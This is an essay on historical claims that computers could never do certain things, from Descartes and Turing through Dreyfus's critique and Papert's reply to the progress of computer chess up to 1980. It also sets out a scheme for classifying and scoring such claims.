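# What Critics Said AI Could Never Do, and What Happened

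## What the critics claimed and how such claims can be judged

Since engineers built the first digital computers in the 1940s, philosophers, linguists, mathematicians and some computer researchers have said that computers would be unable to do certain things. Early examples were high-level chess, translation, mathematical discovery, conversation and common sense. A *barrier claim* is a published statement that machines cannot do a named thing, whether at all, by a given method or within a given time. Computers have since done many of the things critics named but not others, and for a few it is hard to say what a computer could do to settle the matter.

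People use this record as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Optimists point to tasks that critics said artificial intelligence (AI) could never do but has since done. Sceptics answer that AI researchers have long promised too much too soon. Judging either argument requires counting the predictions that failed, and that count varies greatly with how one interprets each critic's claim.

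### Descartes, Turing and the machines people had seen

The French philosopher René Descartes made an early and careful version of the claim in 1637. He imagined machines built to look and act like people, and thought two tests would always expose them. The first was language, because he thought a machine could utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right place, but could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. The second was breadth, because he thought a machine might do many things as well as any person, or better, but would still fail at others.

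Descartes reasoned that human reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion, while a machine acts through its organs and needs a particular arrangement of them for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for practical purposes, for a machine to have enough organs "to act in all the occurrences of life". He also did not consider success at a narrow task evidence of a mind, since a clock keeps time more exactly than a person does and nobody thinks it has one.

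The weak point is the premise that a new action needs new parts, which is not true of digital computers. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained why to a general readership in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a machine with a store that holds numbers, an executive unit that carries out simple operations on them, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The store also holds the instructions, coded as numbers. One instruction might make the machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302. Another might make it jump to a different instruction if some position contains zero and otherwise carry on, which lets the machine repeat a stretch of work until a condition holds. To get new behaviour, a programmer changes the table of instructions, called the program, and leaves the machinery alone.

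Turing concluded that, with enough storage and speed, one digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so people need not build a new device for each new task. This removes Descartes's reason for his conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. A program for all the occurrences of life might still be too long for anyone to write, and much of the later argument is about whether people could write it or a machine could learn it.

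Turing also collected the objections he kept hearing. Each granted everything machines had done so far but claimed that no one would ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising unconsciously from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and each useless for anything slightly different from its one narrow job, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore silly.

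Turing thought many of the limits people saw in machines came from small storage. In his view, the complaint that a machine cannot behave in many different ways meant only that it cannot store much. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare; the Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits. The complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confused errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. A machine that works exactly as designed makes no errors of functioning, but if it draws general conclusions from examples, some will be wrong.

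The diagnosis fits casual doubters better than it fits the critics of the 1960s, several of whom knew the programs well and gave specific reasons for expecting them to fail. But Turing noticed a second habit that does recur among serious critics. When someone describes a method by which a machine could do the supposedly impossible thing, the objector is often unmoved because the method is mechanical and therefore seems "rather base", and the disagreement is then no longer about whether a machine can do it.

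### The forecasts the critics were answering

Most AI research in the 1950s and 1960s was on what people now call symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules written by people to explicit symbols. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes the assumption behind it as the idea that intelligence is the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. The practical obstacle was *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities grows too quickly for a program to examine them all. A chess position typically offers around thirty legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play three moves deep for each side faces roughly 730 million sequences, and each further move by either side multiplies the total by thirty. The standard remedy was the *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that reduces the number of possibilities a program examines, such as looking at captures and checks first.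 However, a heuristic can also discard the best move.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, argued that heuristics had changed what computers could be used for. Simon delivered their address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and it was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They said computers had so far helped with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but most executive decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words and often has only a vague goal. They said heuristic programs were beginning to handle such problems. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include their evidence: a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw that found proofs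 of theorems in logic, another that learned to tell two printed characters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

He then made four forecasts for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from ...".
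2. A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer will write music to which critics grant considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories will take the form of programs, or of statements in words about what such programs are like.

Only the chess forecast has a test that nobody could dispute. To judge the others, someone must decide which theorems are important, which critics count, and what "most" means. Simon also made a broader prediction, without a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. Brey reports that Simon set a date in 1965, when he predicted that computers would be able to do any human task by 1985, and that Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted in 1967 that AI would reach all its important goals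 within a generation.

The replies began almost at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman sent the journal a sarcastic *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, in which he offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), who became the field's best-known critic, quoted all four forecasts near the start of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In it, he hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, the tenth anniversary of the speech, to compare their vision with reality.

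This setting affects how one should read the critics. A critic answering a forecast of "within ten years" may mean only "not within ten years", but someone who reads the reply decades later, without the forecast, can easily take it to mean "never".

### Five kinds of claim

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into those with dates, scenarios, plans, and a fourth class that includes both warnings about particular problems and outright claims of impossibility. That fourth class is too broad for the critics' statements, which divide better into five kinds.

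A *state report* describes what machines could do when it was written. One example is "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", from Dreyfus's 1965 report. No later machine can make this false, because it is only about the programs of 1965. The wording still needs care, since Dreyfus himself mentions a 1957 program that had played two games that other researchers called "passable amateur" chess. State reports often become stronger claims as people repeat them. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Later readers took this as a limit on all computers. The physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out in 1949 that her statement did not imply this, and Turing agreed that Lovelace had described the machines of her own day, based on the evidence she had.

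In a *dated forecast*, a critic claims that something will not happen before a stated time. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard researcher who built an early mechanical dictionary for translation, wrote in 1963 that "in the foreseeable future" print-reading machines would cope only with very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus quotes him with approval. The loose date makes the forecast hard to score exactly, but it covers only the years just ahead, so what scanners did decades later does not prove it wrong.

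A *method claim* applies to only one way of building programs. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who studied pattern recognition, observed that programs of their time could not invent their own features, the measurable properties by which a program tells one letter from another. People had to supply the features, so the programs were "forever restricted by the ingenuity or arbitrariness of their programmers". Despite the word "forever", the restriction applies only while people supply the features, and Selfridge and Neisser presented it as a problem for researchers to solve. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted by training on examples, later learned features for themselves. That success counts in favour of what Selfridge and Neisser wrote.

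An *in-principle claim*, the strongest kind, is that no program, or no digital computer, could ever do a given thing. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines cannot match the human mind because of a result by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed how to construct, in any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system contains no proof of this sentence". The system cannot prove the sentence, but Lucas held that a person can see that it is true. Turing had already answered an argument of this type in 1950 by noting that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits. Armstrong and colleagues add that Lucas treats a real program as if it were an ideal reasoner that knows every consequence of its axioms, which no actual computer is. They also find it unclear how anyone could test his conclusion, since it puts no limit on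 what a machine can accomplish. The most they can draw from it is the much weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. When an in-principle claim does name a specific task, one success at the task refutes it, though repeated failures cannot prove it.

Finally, a *claim about meaning* denies that a machine's performance, however good, would amount to real understanding or thought. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that machine would not equal brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". A good sonnet from a computer does not refute this, because Jefferson's condition concerns how the sonnet is written. Turing guessed that Jefferson might still accept a long enough conversation as a test if the machine had to explain why it wrote "a summer's day" and whether "a winter's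 day" would have done as well.

Critics seldom say which of the five kinds of claim they are making, and the same words can express any of them. Suppose someone had written "computers can't play chess" in 1965. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Whether the writer was wrong depends on which kind of claim they meant.

| Kind of claim | What the sentence amounts to | How it looks after 1997 |
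|---|---|---|
| State report | No program existing in 1965 plays chess well | Accurate when written, and Deep Blue has no bearing on it |
| Dated forecast | No computer will be champion by the end of 1967 | Correct |
| Method claim | Programs that copy the rules of thumb of human masters will not reach champion level | Undecided until one looks at how Deep Blue chose its moves |
| In-principle claim | No digital computer could ever beat the world champion | Refuted |
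| Claim about meaning | A computer that wins is still not really playing chess | No match could settle it |

The bottom row gives a reading that the philosopher John Searle put forward in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, two years after Kasparov lost. ImperialViolet's *jon searle i married a computer* (2002) reproduces the passage in which Searle asks what Deep Blue was thinking about and answers, "Certainly not about chess".

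### Scoring a claim

A fair score needs the critic's exact words, their date, a test that the critic would have accepted at the time, and a verdict.

A claim's original wording and date come first because memory is unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues stress hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how things turned out to think the outcome was obvious. They add that forecasters misremember their own forecasts as better than they were, and they advise reading the prediction as written and disregarding what its author said about it afterwards. In 1998, for example, the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Simon to ask where his chess forecast had appeared. In their exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make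 them again. He may have been thinking of the direction of progress, but he had told his audience in 1957 that a computer would win the chess championship within ten years, and it took forty. Critics' claims should also be judged as written, even when the critics later explained that they had meant something narrower.

Choosing the test takes more judgement. Some critics state one, but for others it has to come from the reason they gave. It is easy to cheat here, and Armstrong and colleagues warn against inflating the claim of a critic one dislikes until any success refutes it, or shrinking the claim of a critic one admires until nothing can. Careful reading does sometimes justify narrowing a claim. They discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The argument leaves room for a program that does better than any person in every situation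 a person will ever meet, though it at first seems to rule out AI altogether. For some objectors, no test exists. Turing expected those who argued from mathematical logic to accept his conversational test as a basis for discussion, but he expected those who argued from the immortal soul to take no interest in any criterion.

Fixing the test in advance also answers the objection that a machine's success doesn't count because its method was too crude. If the critic said a machine could not do a particular task, the claim should be judged by whether a machine does it. The method matters only if the claim was about the method.

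Each claim then gets one of three verdicts. It has *fallen* if a machine has done the thing, it is *standing* if no machine has done it yet, and it is *untestable* if no performance could settle it. These verdicts concern the ability, so they do not by themselves show whether the critic was right. For example, the claim that machines could not play amateur chess fell long ago, but Dreyfus's sentence about the programs of 1965 may still have described them fairly. "Standing" is the weakest verdict, because a lack of money, data or interest can delay an ability for decades, whether or not the critic's reason was correct.

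## Dreyfus's argument that digital computers had reached their limit

Hubert Dreyfus became interested in AI through his students in the early 1960s, when he was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Brey, the students told him that Marvin Minsky's laboratory was making those theories obsolete by building a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist, and spent the summer of 1964 at RAND. His report from that summer, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, came out in December 1965. In it he complained that philosophers on both sides argued about thinking machines without defining what sort of machine they meant. His own argument was about digital computers, and he gave reasons why they would fail.

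### Three human abilities

Dreyfus began by noting that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had produced quick early results and confident forecasts, then little further progress. Pattern recognition had been slow from the start, and its forecasts were no more accurate. In August 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed prophecies, relayed a more careful estimate of five years. Both dates passed without a versatile print reader.

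Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, call Dreyfus's case an argument by diagnosis, meaning that he offered the best explanation of the pattern, not a proof. He argued that programs succeeded where they could go through possibilities one at a time, and stalled where people rely on three other abilities.

*Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things outside the focus of attention. To someone who knows a house well, its front looks thicker than a façade because they are dimly aware of the house behind it, though they never consider this as a separate fact. Dreyfus thought chess players find the interesting part of the board in the same way.

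The second ability is *telling the essential from the inessential*, which lets people see what a problem is about before they start solving it. Dreyfus's best evidence was a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that planned proofs in logic. It had twelve operations for transforming a formula, but it planned with only the eight that made large changes and ignored the four that made small ones, such as swapping the order of two terms. The researchers had sorted the operations themselves before they wrote the program, and Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that took insight.

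*Tolerance of ambiguity* lets people be only as precise as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Neither listener works out an exact distance.

Recognising a pattern can take all three abilities. Someone may recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without being able to list features that every Cézanne shares. Dreyfus, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that in such cases there may be no shared features to list.

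### Why discrete steps were supposed to fail

A digital computer handles explicit, unambiguous items in definite steps. AI researchers could argue that people do the same thing unconsciously. Dreyfus called this the associationist assumption, after the school of psychology that broke thought down into simple linked operations, and he spent much of the report attacking it. Newell and Simon had compared a volunteer's spoken account of solving a logic problem with their program's record of solving the same problem, and noted five discrepancies. In one, the volunteer went back to correct an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus argued that only someone who already knew that thought consists of discrete steps could dismiss such discrepancies as details.

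Another defence came from physics. The brain obeys physical laws, equations describe those laws, and a digital computer can solve equations, so in principle it could simulate a brain. Dreyfus accepted this, but he denied that it shows how people think. A chemical solution that settles into equilibrium does not solve the equations a computer would use to predict the result. He also thought the simulation was impractical, because nobody knew the equations for the brain and even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long to compute.

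All this removes a reason for optimism but doesn't establish a limit, and Dreyfus admitted that nobody could say how closely clever programming might approximate human results. To argue for a limit, he turned to the information a program would need. An endless number of facts, he argued, might matter in an everyday situation. A program that plans how to tackle an ill-defined problem must already have a way to identify what is essential to the problem, so it needs another program to plan the planning, and so on until a programmer steps in. Finally, each word's meaning depends on a context of other words, so a program that must fix every meaning exactly would have to fix all of them before it could fix any. He thought people avoid these problems by leaving needs and meanings partly unsettled.

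Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four kinds and gave a verdict on each.

| Kind of task | What marks it | His examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn it by repetition | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Every meaning is explicit; people learn it by rule | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Programmable, and AI's only unqualified success |
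| Complex formal | Formal in principle, but too large to calculate out | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit; people learn it from examples | Riddles, translating natural language, ill-defined problems, varied and distorted patterns | Not programmable at all |

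Paul Armer, who was more optimistic about AI, had asked for milestones, meaning clearly defined tasks that only people could do at the time but that machines might one day do. Dreyfus proposed the non-formal tasks as milestones and argued that a machine that could do them could not be a digital computer. But he also admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. The two claims are consistent only if he meant that nobody could do this in practice.

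### "The boundary is near"

Dreyfus became more confident as the report went on. At the end of its second part he wrote that the slowdown in research suggested the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". In between he argued that a boundary exists, but he acknowledged that this argument left open whether it was "near or far off". His only evidence that it was near was therefore the stagnation he saw in less than a decade of work by a small field.

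Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy to show how early success can mislead. Alchemists distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and for centuries afterwards they kept believing they could turn lead into gold by similar means. Dreyfus added that people did eventually get gold from lead, once they worked on the atomic nucleus. He likewise allowed that an entirely different sort of machine might be intelligent, though its only existing prototype was the brain. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Until someone built one, Dreyfus recommended that people and digital computers work together.

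### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who ran the MIT laboratory with Minsky, answered at length and angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He charged that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. Papert's clearest example was the supposed circle of word and context. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because x depends on y and y depends on x, yet the answer is x = 100 and y = 1. A program can likewise leave several unknowns open and use each to narrow down the others.

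This refutes the claim that a program must get stuck in a loop, but it does not show that anyone could write the equations for a paragraph of English. Papert conceded that ambiguity in speech, images and text was a serious practical problem.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This is slightly unfair, since Dreyfus did say that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines would bring. But he gave the possibility no weight in his conclusion, and this objection has held up best. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation have proved the most effective by a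 wide margin.

Papert's third complaint was that Dreyfus described human ability as infinite. A finite machine will sometimes do worse than someone who can take account of endless facts, but so will any person who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective". The argument therefore shows at most that machines cannot be perfect, which is also true of people. The complaint does not answer Dreyfus's observation that people pass over most irrelevant facts without checking them, which the programs of 1965 had no good way to do.

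Papert was less convincing about stagnation. He rightly pointed out that Dreyfus relied mainly on early papers, many of them from one 1963 anthology. He was also right that cost had delayed print readers, and by 1968 buyers could choose among several dozen kinds. But Dreyfus had measured researchers against their own forecasts, and by that measure symbolic AI did badly for the next two decades. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote the remark in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988).

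Dreyfus and Papert both overlooked neural networks, the approach that later worked. By 1956 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had trained an early neural network, the perceptron, to sort simple patterns, but Dreyfus's 1965 bibliography omits his work. Some researchers expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, and Papert dismissed them as romantics. In 1969 he and Minsky proved that single-layer perceptrons could not compute certain functions without an impractically large number of parts, and they guessed that adding layers would not help much. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks.

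### What neural networks did to the argument

A computer runs a neural network by multiplying and adding numbers in discrete steps, as Dreyfus said a digital computer must. But nobody writes rules for what the network should recognise. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how each weight affected the difference, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After enough examples, the network can handle cases that no programmer described.

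Digital computers running such networks now translate between languages, answer riddles and recognise distorted images, all of which Dreyfus listed as non-formal. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, write that progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts and that computers can solve image and text tasks at human level. None of this required a new sort of computer, so Dreyfus's claim about digital computers fails the test he set in 1965.

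Dreyfus argued in his 1965 report that a computer solving the equations of an analogue device only simulates the device and does not process information as the device does. A defender could therefore say that a digital computer running a network simulates the holistic machine he had called for. That may defend his view of thought, but not his forecast, because he had said that simulating the brain was impossible in practice. He had considered explicit rules for thinking and the full chemistry of the brain, but not a network of highly simplified neurons, which needs neither. Rosenblatt had argued in 1962 that it was easier to specify a physical system and study what it does than to specify the behaviour first and design a system to produce it.

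The case that Dreyfus was vindicated is that the methods he attacked are not the ones that succeeded. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* notes that language models use none of the grammatical parsers, logical forms or knowledge representations that dominated much of late twentieth-century AI. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique of machine learning based on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, accepts that networks avoid the problem Dreyfus described, in which a program needs an endless series of rules about which rules apply. Language models can pick out what is relevant without such rules by using a mechanism called attention, which weighs the parts of a text against one another. Dreyfus's argument still stands if it is read as a claim about hand-written rules. It is uncertain how much this proves, because most researchers moved to networks and nobody knows what several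 more decades of writing rules would have achieved.

Dreyfus cautiously welcomed neural networks. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme and suggested that networks might show that people act intelligently "without having a theory of that world". They discussed a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. A few of its internal units roughly matched features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could state.

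Papert had imagined something similar twenty years earlier. An observer watches a sealed computer sort cubes, finds only rough descriptions of its criterion, and exclaims that programs cannot simulate computers. If a computer can follow a criterion that observers cannot state, then nobody being able to state how people recognise a Cézanne is no evidence that a computer could not recognise one.

The brothers wrote that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail", and did not predict that networks would succeed. Their main worry was generalisation. Any set of examples fits many patterns, just as a number sequence in an intelligence test has several defensible continuations. People share a sense of which one is reasonable. If designers build the reasonable answer into a network, the network will not adapt to contexts they did not plan for. The brothers thought a network might require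 human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body, to acquire that shared sense.

Dreyfus did not change his mind when he reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). According to the Penguin Random House catalogue, he added a lengthy new introduction assessing neural networks. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reads him as faulting both symbolic AI and neural networks for neglecting people's involvement in the world. He therefore cannot get full credit for the success of neural networks, which have gone much further than he gave reason to expect.

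Martin and Williams explain well what Dreyfus missed. He reached his pessimistic verdicts by ruling out alternatives, but he did not consider all of them. He assumed that human know-how could enter a machine only after someone had turned it into rules, when a machine can also draw directly on records of what skilled people did. Martin and Williams trace this idea from Deep Blue's library of past games to ChatGPT, and conclude that Dreyfus would have had to revisit his critique. Their point also answers much of the worry about generalisation. A language model can learn which continuations people find reasonable from the enormous amount of text people have written, so it does not need designers to specify them or a body of its own.

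Recent followers of Heidegger have changed the objection. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* attributes models' false statements to their lack of any grounding in existence. If so, such errors should persist however much models improve in other ways, which people can check. *The Metaphysics We Train* objects that a network calculates relevance without caring about anything. That claim is about meaning, and it differs considerably from the question Dreyfus posed in 1965. He set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious, and asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to show the simple intelligent behaviour of children and some animals.

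## Chess and Go

In his 1965 table of tasks, Dreyfus grouped chess and Go as games that computers could manage only to a small extent. Both have exact rules, so a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play. The obstacle is combinatorial explosion. With about 30 legal moves per position, chess has about 30ⁿ lines of play after n *plies* (single moves by either player), or 729 million after six. Papert took 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers, which gives 7⁶, or 117,649 lines, after six plies. At a million lines a second, a computer would finish the checkers search in about a tenth of a second and the chess search in about twelve minutes.

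Dreyfus thought the difference in quantity between checkers and chess became, in practice, a difference in kind. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, so it didn't need the risky shortcuts that chess required. Papert showed that it could not. Even with only five choices per position, looking twenty plies ahead means examining about 95 trillion lines, which would take three years at a million a second. Yet Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already beaten a former Connecticut champion without searching every possibility, so there was little reason to expect chess programs to fail because they couldn't do so either.

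### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus's better argument started from the recorded comments of a chess player choosing a move. "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," the player begins. Only then does he work out what would happen if he pushed a pawn, the bishop retreated and he gave check with his queen. Dreyfus called the first stage *zeroing in* and the second *counting out*, or going through possibilities one after another. He agreed that computers could count out. But Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and all its possible defenders.

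One objection is that the player may have checked the other moves unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it is odd that it stops at the rook and leaves the rest to slow, conscious counting. If it is inaccurate, it is unclear why counting consciously would help. This is a reasonable argument that people do two different things when they play chess, but it doesn't show that a program must do both, or that a program couldn't pick out the promising area in its own way.

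Dreyfus argued that programs would get stuck because every heuristic he knew of either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine. He concluded that there "will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he called this only a practical objection in a finite game like chess.

Dreyfus thought that better heuristics would run into a deeper problem. A program has to determine, for example, when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether something attacks the piece, what defends it, whether the capture would expose the attacker's king, who is ahead and who has the initiative. Some of those factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition of danger would play crudely, but he argued that one with a fully refined definition would get stuck in a loop and "not be able to play at all". People avoid this because they define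 danger only as precisely as the current move requires.

However, Dreyfus admitted that he didn't know how complete the definition of danger had to be for a program to play "good or even mediocre chess", which is a serious gap in his argument. A program that looks ahead doesn't need a full definition, because it can play out the captures and count the pieces each side has left. A crude evaluation of the position many moves ahead can be more useful than a refined evaluation of the current one.

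### The program that beat Dreyfus

When Dreyfus wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess", his best example was the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Papert thought the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs.

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a good chess player, then wrote Mac Hack. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave it fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of the game. The most important part was a "plausible move generator", which scored the legal moves and kept only the best for the search. Wall's *MacHack Attack* (2008) reports that it kept at most 15 moves at each of the first two plies and 9 at each of the next two. A five-ply search came to 127,575 lines, compared with 24.3 million for a program that considered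 30 moves at every ply. In January 1967 Mac Hack entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, and that year it earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player. It also beat Benjamin Landy, a respected tournament player. BBC Archive's *Could Machines Become Intelligent?* (1970) reports that one chess periodical called his defeat "a disgrace to the human race".

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Papert wrote that the program "very roundly trounced" him, but Herbert Simon, who watched, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to the Chessprogramming wiki. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

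Dreyfus was right about the wording, because his sentence described the state of chess programs at the time. Papert raised a more important point when he asked whether Dreyfus would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear. Dreyfus had offered the poor play of existing programs as evidence that the whole field was near its limit. Within about two years, a program using just the sort of heuristics he expected to stall had passed the level he described, so his evidence was much weaker than he thought.

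Papert also challenged the forecast Dreyfus did make, that "significant developments" would have to wait for a different kind of computer. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was significant, the forecast had failed. If Dreyfus called it insignificant because it was no world champion, he was denying only that machines could outdo nearly everyone, and the researchers he called deluded had hoped for less than that.

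Mac Hack did a rough version of what Dreyfus called "zeroing in." It narrowed down the moves before searching, but it did so by applying written rules to every legal move, one at a time. Dreyfus could fairly say that this was still "counting out."

### Lighthill, McCarthy and Levy's bet

Five years later, programs had improved only modestly. The applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in July 1972, and the Council published his survey with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He judged that the best programs were of "experienced amateur standard", like county club players in England, and that chess masters beat them easily. He gave most of the credit for this standard to the programmers, who had used their own knowledge of chess to write each program's *evaluation function*, a formula for choosing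 moves that scores a position by adding up weighted features such as material. The computer supplied speed and reliability. He added that researchers did not consider learning programs applicable to chess "at present".

Nobody seriously disputed these reports of how well programs played at the time, but John McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford, disputed the explanation in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line, and seldom because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. His account of the weakness was close to Dreyfus's. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would take more than better tree search. A program would have to recognise the patterns that players call "chess ideas", solve simplified versions of a position, such as how to use a passed pawn and an advanced rook together,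 and apply the answer to the full position. He said he could not set a date for this.

In August 1968, at a conference party in Edinburgh, John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and how McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. Others joined later, raising the total to £1,250.

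Levy grew more confident. In a 1973 passage reproduced on PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, he predicted that he would win the bet and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He wrote that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

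David Levy won in Toronto in 1978, beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a large Control Data computer, by 3.5 to 1.5, according to The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. He also beat the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In December 1989 the machine Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match, and its builders collected a $5,000 prize, $1,000 of which was Levy's own money, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

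Levy's forecasts for 1978 and 1988 were correct, but his looser ones, about International Masters and world champions, were wrong. He knew the programs of the time well enough to judge the next ten or fifteen years. However, he based his longer forecasts on a "lack of conceptual progress", and the programs that beat him needed little conceptual progress.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Programmers needed a way to skip work without missing anything. The standard method, already known in the 1960s, is *alpha-beta search*. Suppose a program has found that its first possible move leads to an equal position at worst. It then finds that one of the opponent's replies to its second possible move wins its queen. It can stop examining the second move, because that move is already worse than the first and any better replies would only make it worse still. The program applies the same reasoning for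 both sides at every level of the tree.

Unlike Mac Hack's plausible-move generator, alpha-beta never discards a move that would have changed the answer, so it makes the same choice as a full search to the same depth. How much it reduces the search depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the program always tries the best move first, a six-ply search with 30 moves per position examines about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million. The number still grows exponentially, roughly as 30 to the power of n/2 for a search of n plies, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same effort. Alpha-beta and faster machines greatly eased the problem Dreyfus had described, in which a program must either throw out good moves or face too many possibilities to search.

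Researchers gradually gave up on making chess programs consider only a few moves, as human players do. T. A. Marsland recounts in *Computer Chess and Search* how two programs tied for first at the 1980 computer championship: Belle, which searched every move deeply, and Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only a handful. Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and noted that AI researchers were slow to accept it.

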